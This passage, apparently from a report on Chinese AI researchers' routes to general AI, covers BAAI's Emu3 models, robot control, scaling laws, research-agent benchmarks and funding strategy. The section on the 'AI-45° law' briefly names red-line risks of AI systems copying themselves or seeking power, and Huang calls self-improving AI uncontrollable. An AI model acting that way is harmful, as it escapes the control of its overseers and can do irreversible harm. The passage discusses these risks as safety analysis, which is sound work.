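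This argument answers people who demand an explanation first, but not those who think the models have learned about words and not about the world. Those critics can accept that the models work and still ask what their limits are. BAAI's research is a better reply to them, because if text is too narrow, a model can also learn from pictures, video and movement.

### How Emu3 turns a picture into tokens

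Huang's main evidence is Emu3, a BAAI model that learns from text, images and video with next-token prediction alone. The team did the work in 2024, and *Nature* published the research in February 2026. *Emu3* (2024), by Wang Xinlong's team, gives the technical details.

Pictures don't divide into tokens as easily as text does, so the team trained a separate network, the tokenizer, to describe them with a fixed list of 32,768 visual codes. Each code stands for a patch of about eight by eight pixels, so a 512 by 512 picture becomes a grid of 64 by 64 codes, or 4,096 tokens. The colours in one patch take up 1,536 bits in an ordinary uncompressed image, while a code takes up 15. A second part of the tokenizer turns the codes back into a picture, with some loss of detail. For video, the tokenizer compresses four frames at a time into the same number of tokens.

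Jin's (2026) *Guangming Daily* report, *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”*, gives Huang's explanation for general readers. Huang calls the tokens digital building blocks and compares the model's job to a word-chain game in which it always has to guess the next block.

In most training examples the caption comes first, then a note of the picture's size, then the visual tokens. In some of them the caption comes last. When the caption comes first, predicting the next token means drawing the picture, and when it comes last, it means describing the picture. The same exercise therefore teaches both skills. The model tries to minimise a single quantity:

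L = −Σ wᵢ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and wᵢ is 1 for a text token and 0.5 for a visual one. If the model gives the correct text token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61, and at 0.4 it falls to 0.92. The team halved the penalty for visual tokens to stop pictures from dominating, since a picture with 4,096 tokens might have a caption of only 100.

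Emu3 has 8 billion parameters and a design close to that of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. It can process up to 131,072 tokens at once, slightly more than it needs for a five-second video at 24 frames a second and 512 by 512 pixels. Such a video has 120 frames, or 30 groups of four, and each group takes 4,096 tokens, for a total of 122,880.

### How it compares with specialised models

Most image and video generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise over the whole picture and removes it step by step. Huang compares this to ink dispersing in water, but in reverse. Systems that answer questions about pictures usually join a language model to a separate visual encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which turns each picture into features the language model can use. Emu3 needs neither diffusion nor such an encoder, although its tokenizer is also a separately trained network.

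The *Emu3* team compared it with well-known specialised models of the time:

| Test | Emu3 | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (drawing what a prompt asks for, out of 1) | 0.66 | SDXL 0.55, DALL-E 3 0.67, Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |
| DPG-Bench (drawing from long prompts, out of 100) | 80.60 | SDXL 74.65, DALL-E 3 83.50 |
| VBench (making video, out of 100) | 80.96 | OpenSora 1.2 79.76, Kling 81.85, Gen-3 82.32 |
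| SEEDBench (questions about images, out of 100) | 68.2 | LLaVA-1.6 64.7 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images, out of 1,000) | 687 | LLaVA-1.6 532 |
| MMBench (varied visual questions, out of 100) | 58.5 | LLaVA-1.6 67.4 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images, out of 100) | 31.6 | LLaVA-1.6 35.1 |

Emu3 was competitive with good specialised models of 2023 and 2024 but not with the best of them. The GenEval comparison slightly favours Emu3, because another AI model expanded the short prompts for Emu3 and DALL-E 3 but apparently not for SDXL. On VBench, Emu3 was the only autoregressive model among 14. Its videos had the most movement but were the worst at showing the human action in the prompt, scoring 77.71 while every rival scored above 86.

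The team also trained the pretrained model further, separately for drawing and for answering questions. The scores therefore show that one kind of pretraining can lead to both skills, but not that a single finished model is good at everything.

Huang makes the stronger claim that diffusion can't capture deep logical relationships in language, which overstates the case. In 2025 researchers in China released LLaDA, a language model that uses diffusion, and Google demonstrated another, though the leading language models still seem to be autoregressive.

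### A robot that predicts its own movements

Huang said that the team also turned Emu3 into a robot controller, and that it did as well as systems designed for robots on a test called CALVIN. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at BAAI, describe such a model in *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*. Their model, UniVLA, starts from Emu3's pretrained parameters.

Seven numbers describe each movement of the robot's arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. UniVLA plans ten movements at a time, or 70 numbers. To shorten this list, Wang and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. It rewrites the motion as a steady component plus a series of increasingly fast wobbles. If the arm moves right at a constant speed for ten steps, a single number describes its motion in that direction. Real movements are nearly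 as smooth, so a few tokens are usually enough. The 1,024 possible action tokens replace the last entries in the language vocabulary, and the model then reads and writes a single sequence of instruction, camera image, movement, new image and next movement.

In the CALVIN benchmark, a simulated arm gets five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before it fails. In a setting it had not seen in training, UniVLA completed the first instruction 98.9% of the time and all five 75.1% of the time, for an average of 4.41. When its training also included the test setting, it averaged 4.63. The best earlier systems in the comparison averaged 4.28 and 4.49, respectively.

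The team also tested which kinds of training made the difference. When UniVLA learned only from the demonstrations for the test, it averaged 1.46. Extra training on other robots' movements lowered the average to 0.52, because those movements didn't match. But when it first learned to predict what would happen next in 622,000 robot videos, given the instruction but no record of the movements, it averaged 4.61. Without this stage, it still reached 4.42 if it practised predicting images while it learned to move, which fits Huang's remark that his approach doesn't need the extra video training some others need. The conference version of *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* adds that learning to generate images also improves a model's visual understanding.

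This is probably the best evidence for Huang's view that prediction teaches a model about the world, because the videos contained no information about how to move the arm but still helped the model act. But the evidence comes from simulated tabletop tasks. In another simulator, UniVLA grasped a green block in 95.8% of attempts but stacked it on a yellow one in only 33.3%.

Other researchers have found Emu3 useful. *Chain of World* (2026), for example, started with its parameters and trained on about 237,000 robot clips. But the case for predicting tokens strictly in order is weaker than the case for turning everything into tokens. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) also puts text, images and actions into one set of tokens, but uses diffusion to refine future images and actions together. The paper reports leading results on CALVIN and speeds four times those of autoregressive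 methods.

### What Emu3.5 changed

BAAI released a successor in October 2025. *Emu3.5* (2025), by Wang Xinlong's team, describes a model with 34.1 billion parameters, more than four times as many as Emu3, trained on over 13 trillion tokens. Much of the data came from 63 million internet videos averaging six and a half minutes, or about 790 years of footage. The team kept roughly one frame every four seconds and put the words spoken in the video between the frames. For a cooking video, the model might be given a picture of chopped onions and the cook's next sentence, and then have to predict a picture of onions in a pan. The team calls this predicting the next state, but the training objective is still next-token prediction.

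In other ways, the method became less pure. The team trained Emu3 from scratch but started Emu3.5 from Alibaba's language model Qwen3. They also added reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities such as accurate lettering and consistent faces.

Emu3.5 originally took 512 seconds to produce a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture one token at a time, or 120 seconds with BAAI's optimised software. To speed this up, the team adapted the trained model to fill in all of a picture's tokens at once and correct them over several rounds, which is a form of diffusion. The times fell to 22 and 10 seconds respectively, while the DPG-Bench score slipped only from 88.26 to 87.46. A second diffusion model turns the key frames into continuous video. Huang's claim that autoregressive training can unify different kinds of data still holds, because the model learned nearly everything by predicting tokens in order,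 but "purely autoregressive" describes its image generation less accurately than its training.

Emu3.5 raised the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.86. The team also had ChatGPT compare the model's output with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. ChatGPT rated Emu3.5's illustrated stories better in 49.2% of cases and Google's in 40.5%, with the rest tied. On robot tasks the figures were 67.1% and 30.5%, but the models only wrote out the steps and drew how each would end, without operating a robot. Only 10 of the 331 test cases used photographs newly taken in real rooms. The team lists evaluation among the areas it still needs to improve. BAAI was still presenting Emu3.5 among its main models at its June 2026 conference, according to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026).

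### Has scaling run out?

Huang thinks that people who say scaling has reached its limits are confusing scaling with language. Only language data has run out, in his view. A common way of writing the scaling law for text shows what he means:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If the supply of text is fixed, adding parameters will not reduce the last term.

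Huang wants to increase D with other kinds of data. He said that today's training largely leaves out material properties, such as whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass. He would add measurements from scientific experiments, down to the behaviour of molecules. He told Zhidongxi that people will increasingly collect data live, and that wearable sensors and recordings of brain activity will become the most important sources for robots and world models.

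But the formula only describes the effect of adding more data of the same kind. A trillion measurements of molecules might improve a model's predictions about molecules and nothing else. The UniVLA results show that adding other kinds of data could help or hurt, since video helped the robot a great deal and other robots' movements made it worse.

Huang also said that Emu3.5 had begun to predict physical events as its parameters, data and computing power grew, and he took this as a sign that scaling laws apply to the physical world. The published evidence doesn't establish this, because the steady fall in the model's error on nine sets of unfamiliar examples shows one model improving during training. To establish a scaling law, the team would have to train several models of different sizes in the same way and compare them. Comparing Emu3 with Emu3.5 isn't enough, because the size, data, tokenizer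 and starting point all changed.

In its strongest form, Huang's claim is almost impossible to refute. He said that scaling will not end as long as the world is infinitely complex and people can supply deeper data about it, so anyone could blame a failure on not having the right data. BAAI could test a narrower version by training a series of larger and larger models on video and scientific data. Huang would be wrong if the error stopped falling while plenty of unused data remained, or if it kept falling but the models became no better at handling unfamiliar objects or planning new tasks. If a model trained on everything did no better than several specialised models at the same total cost, there would be little reason to prefer a single route.

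### Three people, mostly one view

Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, can sound as if he disagrees with his chairman. When he presented BAAI's ten AI trends for the year in January 2026, he said that competition was no longer about parameter counts and that the field was moving "from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world" (Zhang Xinyue, 2026, *China’s BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*). The trends report describes this as a new paradigm, in which models learn about causes, space and time.

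Wang and Huang differ mostly in wording. Both were senior leads on Emu3.5, which predicts the next state by predicting the next token, and Jin describes it as extending the earlier method. Wang emphasizes that what the model predicts is new, while Huang emphasizes that the method hasn't changed. They do differ in emphasis on size. Huang still lists parameters among the things that should grow, and BAAI quadrupled them between the two models. The trends report also suggests using AI-generated data because real data is costly and scarce, while Huang talks mainly about collecting more from the world.

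Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, spoke at a conference in December 2024, when many people in the industry worried that larger models were bringing smaller gains. TMTPost's *Multimodal Large Models on the Horizon, and the AGI Singularity Is Approaching* (2024) reports his view that scaling had not slowed significantly. He said that even if initial training did slow, OpenAI's o1 model had opened a new dimension by spending more time on reasoning before answering. He also called models that combine language, vision and sound the ultimate models for AGI.

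Zhang's view of multimodal models is close to Huang's, but they differ on scaling. Zhang expected gains from using more computing power when a model answers, while Huang expects them from new kinds of training data. Both could be right, and a laboratory could pursue both, but Zhang's argument would favor spending on chips for running models and Huang's would favor spending on data collection.

### Dates

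Zhang gave no year for general AI in that speech, despite the headline. At the same conference in 2023, he had predicted that large-scale commercial use of generative AI might arrive within 18 months to two years, or by about the end of 2025. A year later, he pointed to American business software as a sign that this was happening and said China was well behind in that market.

Huang has less reason to predict when general AI will arrive, since he thinks it partly has. But in June 2026 he told Zhidongxi that robots could reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, by 2028 or 2029, if engineers can give them physical common sense and control their energy use. The forecast is bold, given that he said in the same interview that the world models he wants for such robots are still at an early stage.

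Huang was less definite about AI that improves itself. He called it feasible but uncontrollable, though he didn't want to exaggerate the danger. He suggested that people and AI might coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and people need food. But people also need electricity, so these needs overlap.

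## Zhou Bowen and the Shanghai laboratory: scientific discovery as the test

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds on large language models, as Huang Tiejun does, but shares Zhu Songchun's doubt that making them larger will be enough. He thinks general AI will come through systems that combine broad ability with expertise, and that scientific research is the task that will force them to develop the abilities they lack.

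### Specialized generalist AI

*通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径* (郑, 2024) reports that Zhou told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that the path to general AI has two dimensions, expertise and generality. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players of chess and Go but couldn't do anything else. Large models could attempt almost anything, but he thought their expertise was improving very slowly given how much energy and data they used. In his view, the most valuable systems would outperform 90% of professionals in some field while keeping their general ability.

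Zhang, Qi and Zhou developed the idea more fully that month in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). They define general AI as a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and measure progress towards it along two axes. Speciality is how well a system does a task compared with people, from an unskilled person up through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Generality is how many kinds of task it can do. An early chatbot that wrote passable poems, letters and code would score well on generality and badly on speciality, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would do the reverse.

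A specialized generalist starts with expertise in one field and adds more:

| Stage | Expert skills (90th percentile or better) | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | One field | About that of an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | About 20% of typical tasks | At least that of the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | About 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles |
| 4. Expert general AI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The 90th percentile or better |

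In 2024 Zhang and colleagues thought a few medical language models were close to the first stage and no system had reached the second. The case for this approach is mostly practical, because a system that is expert at something valuable will get used, and its use will produce good data for improving it.

Some of the thresholds are rather arbitrary. The 20% comes from the 80/20 rule, a rough pattern in things like wealth. Zhang and colleagues don't show that a fifth of all skills would cover four-fifths of situations. They also treat "skilled adults" and "human experts" as the same people, although beating 90% of regular chess players is much easier than beating 90% of grandmasters.

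The abilities they want from such a system are close to Zhu's three marks of general AI. It should keep learning an unlimited stream of tasks, discover new knowledge and new tasks for itself, and pursue goals that fit human values. But they call language models a crucial backbone for these abilities, while Zhu wants to design the architecture first.

Zhang and colleagues' own design borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A doctor recognises a common rash at a glance but has to work through the possibilities for a strange one. The design would strengthen both kinds of thinking in a model, teach it to combine them, and then let it improve by interacting with its surroundings. Zhou (2024) named the architecture SAGE in a companion article, *Building AGI through Specialized Generalist AI*, in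 the *Communications of CCF*.

The complaint that large models gain expertise very slowly was reasonable in mid-2024 but is much weaker now, because general models have become very good programmers and some can find mathematical proofs. Huang could take this progress as support for a single general method. Zhou could reply that the companies achieved it by training their models heavily on code and mathematics, which is close to what he recommended.

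### Where 88% and 3% come from

Zhou gave the second half of his argument at the same conference on 17 July 2026. China Science Daily published an abridged version of the speech as *今天的大模型“不知道自己不知道什么”* (2026) ("Today's large models don't know what they don't know"). In it, he said that AI's success rate in coding had risen from under 5% to over 88% in about eighteen months, while the best models had stayed at 3% on end-to-end research, in which an AI takes a project from the question to the final report. He concluded that research is "the next coding".

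The coding figure is hard to trace because the published speech doesn't name a benchmark. The benchmark can't be SWE-bench Verified, the most widely quoted test of fixing real software bugs, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 49% on it in October 2024. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. In the speech it is a success rate, but in an interview by 黄 (2026), in *WAIC大咖说*, it is the rate at which AI-written code is usable, which could mean code that passes its tests or code that programmers decide to keep. Coding models certainly improved enormously, but the exact numbers can't be relied on.

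The research figure has a clearer origin. Zhou credited it to the Allen Institute, an American research non-profit, and it matches a result from the institute's AstaBench, a collection of 11 benchmarks for scientific AI. The matching result is for E2E-Bench-Hard (E2E means "end-to-end"), whose 40 test projects are all in AI and language processing, so an agent can do them entirely on a computer. In one project, the agent has to develop a better way to extract medication details from clinical text, using specified models, comparisons and accuracy measures.

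A second AI marks each project against a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the agent built the proposed method, ran it several times and tested the results for statistical significance. To complete a project, an agent has to meet every one. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, explain the low scores with a simple calculation. If a project has ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one 70% of the time, it will complete the whole project with a probability of

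0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The best agents did in fact complete 3% of the hard projects, and no agent got above 5% on either version of the test. Zhou knows that the individual steps go much better, and said in the speech that most models get 60% to 70% of the way.

His claim that the score hadn't moved in eighteen months is doubtful. The institute released the benchmark on 26 August 2025, as Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025) shows, less than eleven months before he spoke. The score has also moved since. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Zhejiang University research agent, running on a DeepSeek model, that completed four of the 40 projects, or 10%. It met 416 of the 507 requirements, or 82%, and averaged nearly ten hours and about $15 per project. Most of its failures were omissions: it didn't repeat a run, couldn't load an outside model, or skipped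 the experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes.

This result also shows how misleading the 3% is. The projects have 12.7 requirements on average, and 0.82 to the power of 12.7 is about 8%, close to the 10% the agent achieved. If the agent met 95% of the requirements, the same calculation would give about 52%. The share of completed projects can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise very quickly, even while agents improve steadily. And an agent could complete every project without discovering anything important, because the benchmark supplies the hypothesis and mainly rewards thoroughness.

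Zhou cited two other tests. His laboratory made one with 100 scientists from ten fields, and he said the best models scored under 50 out of 100. The other, *NatureBench* (2026), turns 90 papers from *Nature*'s sister journals into computing problems. AI agents get the data but not the paper or its method, can't search the web, and try to beat the published result. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, beat it by a clear margin on 17.8% of the problems and matched it on 47.8%. Zhou gave the first figure in his speech but left the second out of the published text.

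In 黄's interview, AI seems to do much worse on the same test, with the best model unable to reproduce a single *Nature*-level result even when given all the references and data. *NatureBench* didn't test reproduction, and the best agent did better than the original scientists on 16 of the 90 problems. The benchmark isn't fully independent of Zhou. One of the organisations behind it is Frontis.AI, which seems to be the English name of the start-up he founded, and the benchmark's contact author appears to be the Zhang Kaiyan who co-wrote the 2024 paper.

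AI had become considerably better at scientific work by the autumn. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* tests agents on 70 tasks from researchers' own work in five fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, completed 68.1% of them, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 63.3%. The tasks are already defined, so they don't test whether AI can choose a good research question, but the results show that AI can already do much of the skilled work in research.

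### Why coding came first

Zhou's explanation is that feedback comes faster in programming than in science. A model can often test a program within seconds and try again at once, but a scientific hypothesis may take months to check. If each experiment takes a month, the model gets only twelve attempts a year.

The feedback in science is also less reliable. Zhou pointed out that one AI conference may reject a paper that the next one names as its best, so a rejection doesn't show that the idea was wrong. The more complex the task, the less a model can learn from the outcome. If a project involving 200 decisions fails, the model learns that something went wrong but not which decision to change.

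He described two more obstacles in the July speech. Models mostly observe the world without acting on it, so they learn which things occur together but not what causes what. And scientists publish their successes, so models rarely see the failed attempts that taught the scientists what to do.

He therefore wants models to learn by interacting with the physical world as well as from existing data, to reason through long projects without quick feedback, and to learn from failure instead of only imitating correct answers. A model that could do all this would reach what he calls its "scientific metacognition moment" (科学元认知时刻), when it can recognise the limits of its own knowledge and go beyond them.

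This explains fairly well why AI has advanced fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it explains the *NatureBench* results less well. Those problems are also scored automatically, yet the agents usually failed. Choosing the wrong method accounted for 45.1% of the failures, and running out of computing time for another 24.4%. When agents succeeded, they most often did so by turning a scientific problem into a familiar prediction task (45.5% of cases). Faster feedback might help models learn to choose better methods, but these results are evidence that judgement is a separate problem.

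Zhou calls research the final exam for AI and says it will raise the limits of machine intelligence. As a test of general intelligence, it could be too hard, because most people have general intelligence but never make a scientific discovery. It could also be too narrow, because AlphaFold solved a famous problem in biology without being able to hold a conversation. Zhou told Huang's newspaper that AlphaFold succeeded because its problem had a huge number of possible answers, a clear goal and plenty of training data, and that few scientific problems have all three. So his real test is whether one system can do research in many fields, including those where the goal is unclear.

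He suggested one himself. If an AI of today's ability had existed in 1905 and studied special relativity and the relevant geometry, he thinks it might have worked out general relativity on its own. Researchers could try something similar by training a model only on texts from before a certain date and testing whether it makes discoveries that came later.

### The discovery platform

The laboratory's answer to the feedback problem is a platform, Shusheng Duanyan (书生·端砚), which Zhou launched with his July speech. *Shusheng* means "scholar" and is also the Chinese name of the laboratory's models. A *duanyan* is a prized kind of inkstone, which a scholar needs to write. The Paper's *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文* (2026) describes the platform as an upgrade of a 2025 platform and the main product so far of the laboratory's "Everest plan" for AI in science.

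A scientist begins with a question. A large model then reads papers, data and laboratory records to find contradictions and gaps, and a world model predicts what different experiments might show. Several specialised agents draw up a plan. The platform runs the calculations, known as dry work, and sends instructions to equipment in different places for the physical experiments, known as wet work. The results go back to the models. If the results are unexpected, the platform is supposed to reconsider the original question, so that failures become useful data.

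The design also separates memory from reasoning. 央广网's *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (2026), from China National Radio's website, compares the memory in this "Mobius" architecture to an encyclopaedia shared by the whole system, and the reasoning to experts called in as needed. An ordinary language model keeps both in the same parameters. If the separation works, the laboratory could add new findings without retraining the part that reasons. The architecture gives some support to Zhu's side of the argument because its structure is designed, although it contains a large model.

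Zhou's main example is a protein that helps to control genes. Zhang Shuyi's group at Tsinghua University had spent four years trying to improve it by directed evolution, in which scientists change a protein, test the variants, keep the best and repeat. No group can test every variant, because the number grows very quickly with each added change. A protein with 200 amino acids, for example, has 3,800 possible single changes and about 7.2 million possible pairs of changes.

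The group used the platform to find a new combination of changes after two rounds. It worked 77% better than the best version previously reported in *Nature* and 50 times as well as the natural protein. One important change was in a part of the protein that biologists thought had no function. Zhou compared this to AlphaGo's "divine move", which no human player had expected.

This is a good result because the group checked the prediction in a real experiment. But going by the figures, the earlier version was already about 28 times as good as the natural protein (50 ÷ 1.77), so people had made most of the improvement before the platform was used. Neither China Science Daily nor 央广网 gives the number of variants in each round or compares the platform with the machine-learning tools that protein engineers already use. The task had a clear goal and a number to maximise, which makes it more like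 AlphaFold's problem than the open-ended research that Zhou says AI can't yet do.

In September he gave a second example, from electrochemistry. Wuhan University used the platform to search nearly two million combinations of manufacturing conditions, and Zhou said this cut the development time from between five and ten years to one or two. The platform had then been public for only two months, so unless the work began on the earlier version, the saving must be largely an estimate.

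According to 央广网, the laboratory planned to open the platform to scientists worldwide a month after the launch and to release a desktop version a month later. Reports from outside users would give a much better idea of how often the platform succeeds, especially if they include failed projects.

### AGI for science and the six questions

Zhou calls his programme "AGI for science", or AGI4S. In a speech on 12 September 2026, published in full in 上海科技's *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革* (2026), he said that the programme doesn't depend on general AI having arrived. He dates the term to 2024 and uses it to describe a relationship in which science and AI improve each other. AI learns from difficult scientific problems and reliable experimental results, and scientists use AI to find more possibilities to investigate.

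The programme is easier to defend because it could produce useful drugs and materials even if general AI never comes. For the same reason, those successes wouldn't show that research is the way to general AI. Evidence for that would be a model that got better at unrelated work after training on research, as Zhou thinks models did after learning to code.

In the same speech, he reviewed six questions about AI and science that he had posed a year before, on boundaries, prediction, language, work across disciplines, verification and new science. In 2025 he had thought people were likely to overrate the first three and, over ten years, to underrate the last three. He found that language, work across disciplines and verification had since progressed fastest. The other three had progressed more slowly, and he said AI had not yet made the sort of breakthrough that starts a new field of science.

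| Question | His view in 2025 | Progress by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Easily overrated | Slower |
| Prediction | Easily overrated | Slower |
| Language | Easily overrated | Faster |
| Work across disciplines | Easily underrated | Faster |
| Verification | Easily underrated | Faster |
| New science | Easily underrated | Slower |

Four of the six went roughly as he expected, but one year is weak evidence about a ten-year judgement. Language isn't a clear miss either, because the progress he described included a growing recognition that language models aren't enough on their own. He didn't score any of the questions, so the review is mostly his impression.

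China Science Daily's *科学研究是下一个编程* (2026) matches the full text of the speech, but 蒋's *“拿捏”编程之后* (2026) lists "formalisation" instead of language and puts prediction among the faster questions. The full text is more likely to be right.

### The 45-degree law

Zhou is also the senior author of *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024), which proposes that AI safety and capability should improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, a developer who follows this rule moves along a 45-degree line, with some room to deviate. Zhou and his co-authors think that AI has so far fallen well below the line, and they call the result "crippled AI".

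The graph has two warning lines. A model that crosses the first, the yellow line, would need stricter tests and safeguards before its developers went further. Systems beyond the red line, in the corner where capability is high and safety is low, could do irreversible harm, for example by copying themselves, seeking power or helping people make weapons.

The capability and safety axes have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on the scales chosen. If a model goes from 2 to 4 out of ten on both, the line rises at 45 degrees. If the developer marks safety out of 100 instead, the same model goes from 20 to 40 on safety, and the line rises at about 84 degrees. Yang and colleagues don't propose a unit for either axis, so nobody can calculate whether a laboratory is obeying the law.

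Equal rates of improvement are also the wrong aim if safety is already behind. A model that scores 8 on capability and 3 on safety would go to 10 and 5, and the gap would stay the same. Safety would have to improve faster until it caught up.

The yellow line is more useful because it doesn't need a common unit. A developer can decide that a model with a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections, then test for the capability and the protections. Several AI companies have such policies, and Yang and colleagues cite Anthropic's.

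To put the law into practice, they propose a "causal ladder" with three layers, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: noticing associations, predicting the effects of actions, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. In the first layer, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour or remove harmful material from what it has learned. In the second, they intervene, for instance by rating the model's answers or changing features inside the network to see the effect. In the third, the model examines its own choices and considers what different ones would have led to.

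The ladder is a convenient way to sort safety methods, but the analogy with Pearl's ladder is loose. In the second layer, the interventions come mostly from developers, while in the third the model itself reasons. Developers could therefore intervene on a model many times without improving its understanding of causes.

Yang and colleagues add five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. They place most 2024 models at the first level and OpenAI's o1-preview at the second, because it checked safety rules while it reasoned. They leave testing the framework to later work.

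By July 2026 Zhou preferred to compare safety and development to mountain climbing, in which each step up needs a firm foothold. He praised the Chinese leadership for consistently pursuing both. He told The Paper that AI is risky both as a tool that people can misuse and as a thinking thing, like a tiger cub that may turn on its owner when it grows up.

His discovery platform would be a good place to apply the law, since a system that designs proteins and directs laboratory equipment could also help someone make a weapon. The safeguards 央广网 lists are complete records, cross-checks between agents and local processing of confidential data. These would help people trace misuse afterwards, but none would necessarily stop a dangerous experiment.

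### No date for general AI

Zhou doesn't seem to have given a date for general AI. The stages in the 2024 paper have no years, and he has good reason to be careful. He told The Paper about Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer, who once predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years and has since admitted he was wrong. Zhou thinks Hinton overestimated the speed of the technology and underestimated how much its effects depend on social institutions.

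Zhou came closest to a forecast in September, when he said AI needs two or three more leaps in capability before it can properly help scientists at the frontier. If each leap took eighteen months, as he says the leap in coding did, AI would reach that point between late 2029 and early 2031. But Zhou didn't do this calculation or define a leap, and he was talking about a better research assistant, which could arrive well before general AI as his 2024 paper defines it.

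## Scientists who want several routes at once

Zhu Songchun, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen each favour one route to general AI. Other leading Chinese scientists think it is too early to choose, and want China to work on large models, brain-inspired systems and embodied AI at the same time. Hannas and colleagues collected many of these scientists' statements in a January 2025 report for CSET, and concluded that China's research is more varied than America's, where companies have put most of their money into language models. They thought this variety might help China reach general AI first.

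### Who said what

Most of the statements date from 2023 and 2024:

| Scientist | Position | View | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Only AI that mirrors the brain's structure and its evolution will be truly meaningful | October 2022 |
| Huang Tiejun | BAAI | There are three paths: large models, embodied agents and brain emulation | June 2023 |
| Xu Bo and Poo Mu-ming | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Bodies and more brain-like learning would help language models to become general | October 2023 |
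| Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang) | Formerly of Microsoft | ChatGPT's technical route can't produce real intelligence | March 2024 |
| Wu Zhaohui | Vice-minister of science | China should explore several paths | March 2024 |
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua and Zhipu | Scaling has a long way to go but doesn't guarantee general AI, and the brain may offer ideas | March and June 2024 |
| Zheng Qinghua | Tongji University | Large models use too much data, reason weakly and don't know when they are wrong | April 2024 |
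| Zhang Yaqin | Tsinghua AIR | Large models are inefficient and don't truly understand the physical world | June 2024 |
| Li Wu | Beijing Normal University | Adding parameters alone won't produce true intelligence | July 2024 |

These people agree less than the list suggests. Zeng wants to build on a different foundation, while Xu and Poo want to improve the language models China already has. Tang's business is selling language models. Almost anyone could accept Li's statement, including Huang, who wants to add data as well as parameters.

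Hannas and colleagues also count models that handle pictures, video and sound as language models, because they think the extra inputs don't make a model fundamentally more intelligent. Huang's case for general AI depends on the view that they do. He is among the scientists quoted in favour of several routes, and in 2023 he described large models as one of three paths. By 2026 he was calling next-token prediction the only universal path, and he is now the best-known advocate of a single route.

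### When spreading the money makes sense

The argument for several routes doesn't require large models to fail. It only requires that nobody can be sure they will succeed. Suppose there are three routes, and each has a 20% chance of reaching general AI if it gets the whole budget. (These numbers are invented.) If each route still had a 12% chance with a third of the money, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

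1 − 0.88³ ≈ 0.32

or 32%, which is much better than 20%. But if the chance fell in proportion to the money, to just under 7% each, the combined chance would be about 19%, and the country would have done slightly better to choose one.

A lot depends on what each route costs. Training a leading language model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and a laboratory with a third of the money may not be able to compete at all. A few dozen researchers can study brain-inspired networks for far less. This difference in cost favours putting most of the money into large models and small sums into everything else. That isn't so different from the approach in America, where IBM and Intel have both built brain-inspired chips.

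The calculation also assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. They probably don't, because many robots now use large models to interpret instructions and plan. A basic flaw in the models would affect those robots too.

Hannas and colleagues compare China's approach with its early investment in solar panels, an industry it came to dominate. The comparison is weak, because solar panels already worked in 2000 and manufacturers mainly had to make them cheaper, whereas nobody has a working general AI that only needs to be made cheaper.

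### A neuron that waits

The term "brain-inspired" is very broad, since all neural networks borrow loosely from the brain. Zeng is building a platform for general AI on spiking neural networks, a brain-inspired approach that differs substantially from large models.

In an ordinary network, an artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a number. A spiking neuron builds up charge instead. It stays silent until the charge reaches a threshold, then sends out a short pulse and starts again from zero. Between inputs the charge leaks away, so the neuron's response depends on when the inputs arrive. A simple version is:

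V(t) = 0.5 × V(t − 1) + input(t), and the neuron fires if V(t) ≥ 1

A neuron connected to two microphones, one on each side of a robot's head, could detect whether a sound came from straight ahead. Each microphone sends a pulse when it picks up a clap, and each pulse adds 0.6 to the neuron's charge. If somebody claps straight in front of the robot, both pulses arrive in the same step, the charge reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If somebody claps to the left, the right microphone's pulse might arrive two steps late. By then the first 0.6 has leaked away to 0.15, so the second pulse raises the charge only to 0.75 and the neuron doesn't fire. A neuron that only added up its inputs would reach 1.2 both times.

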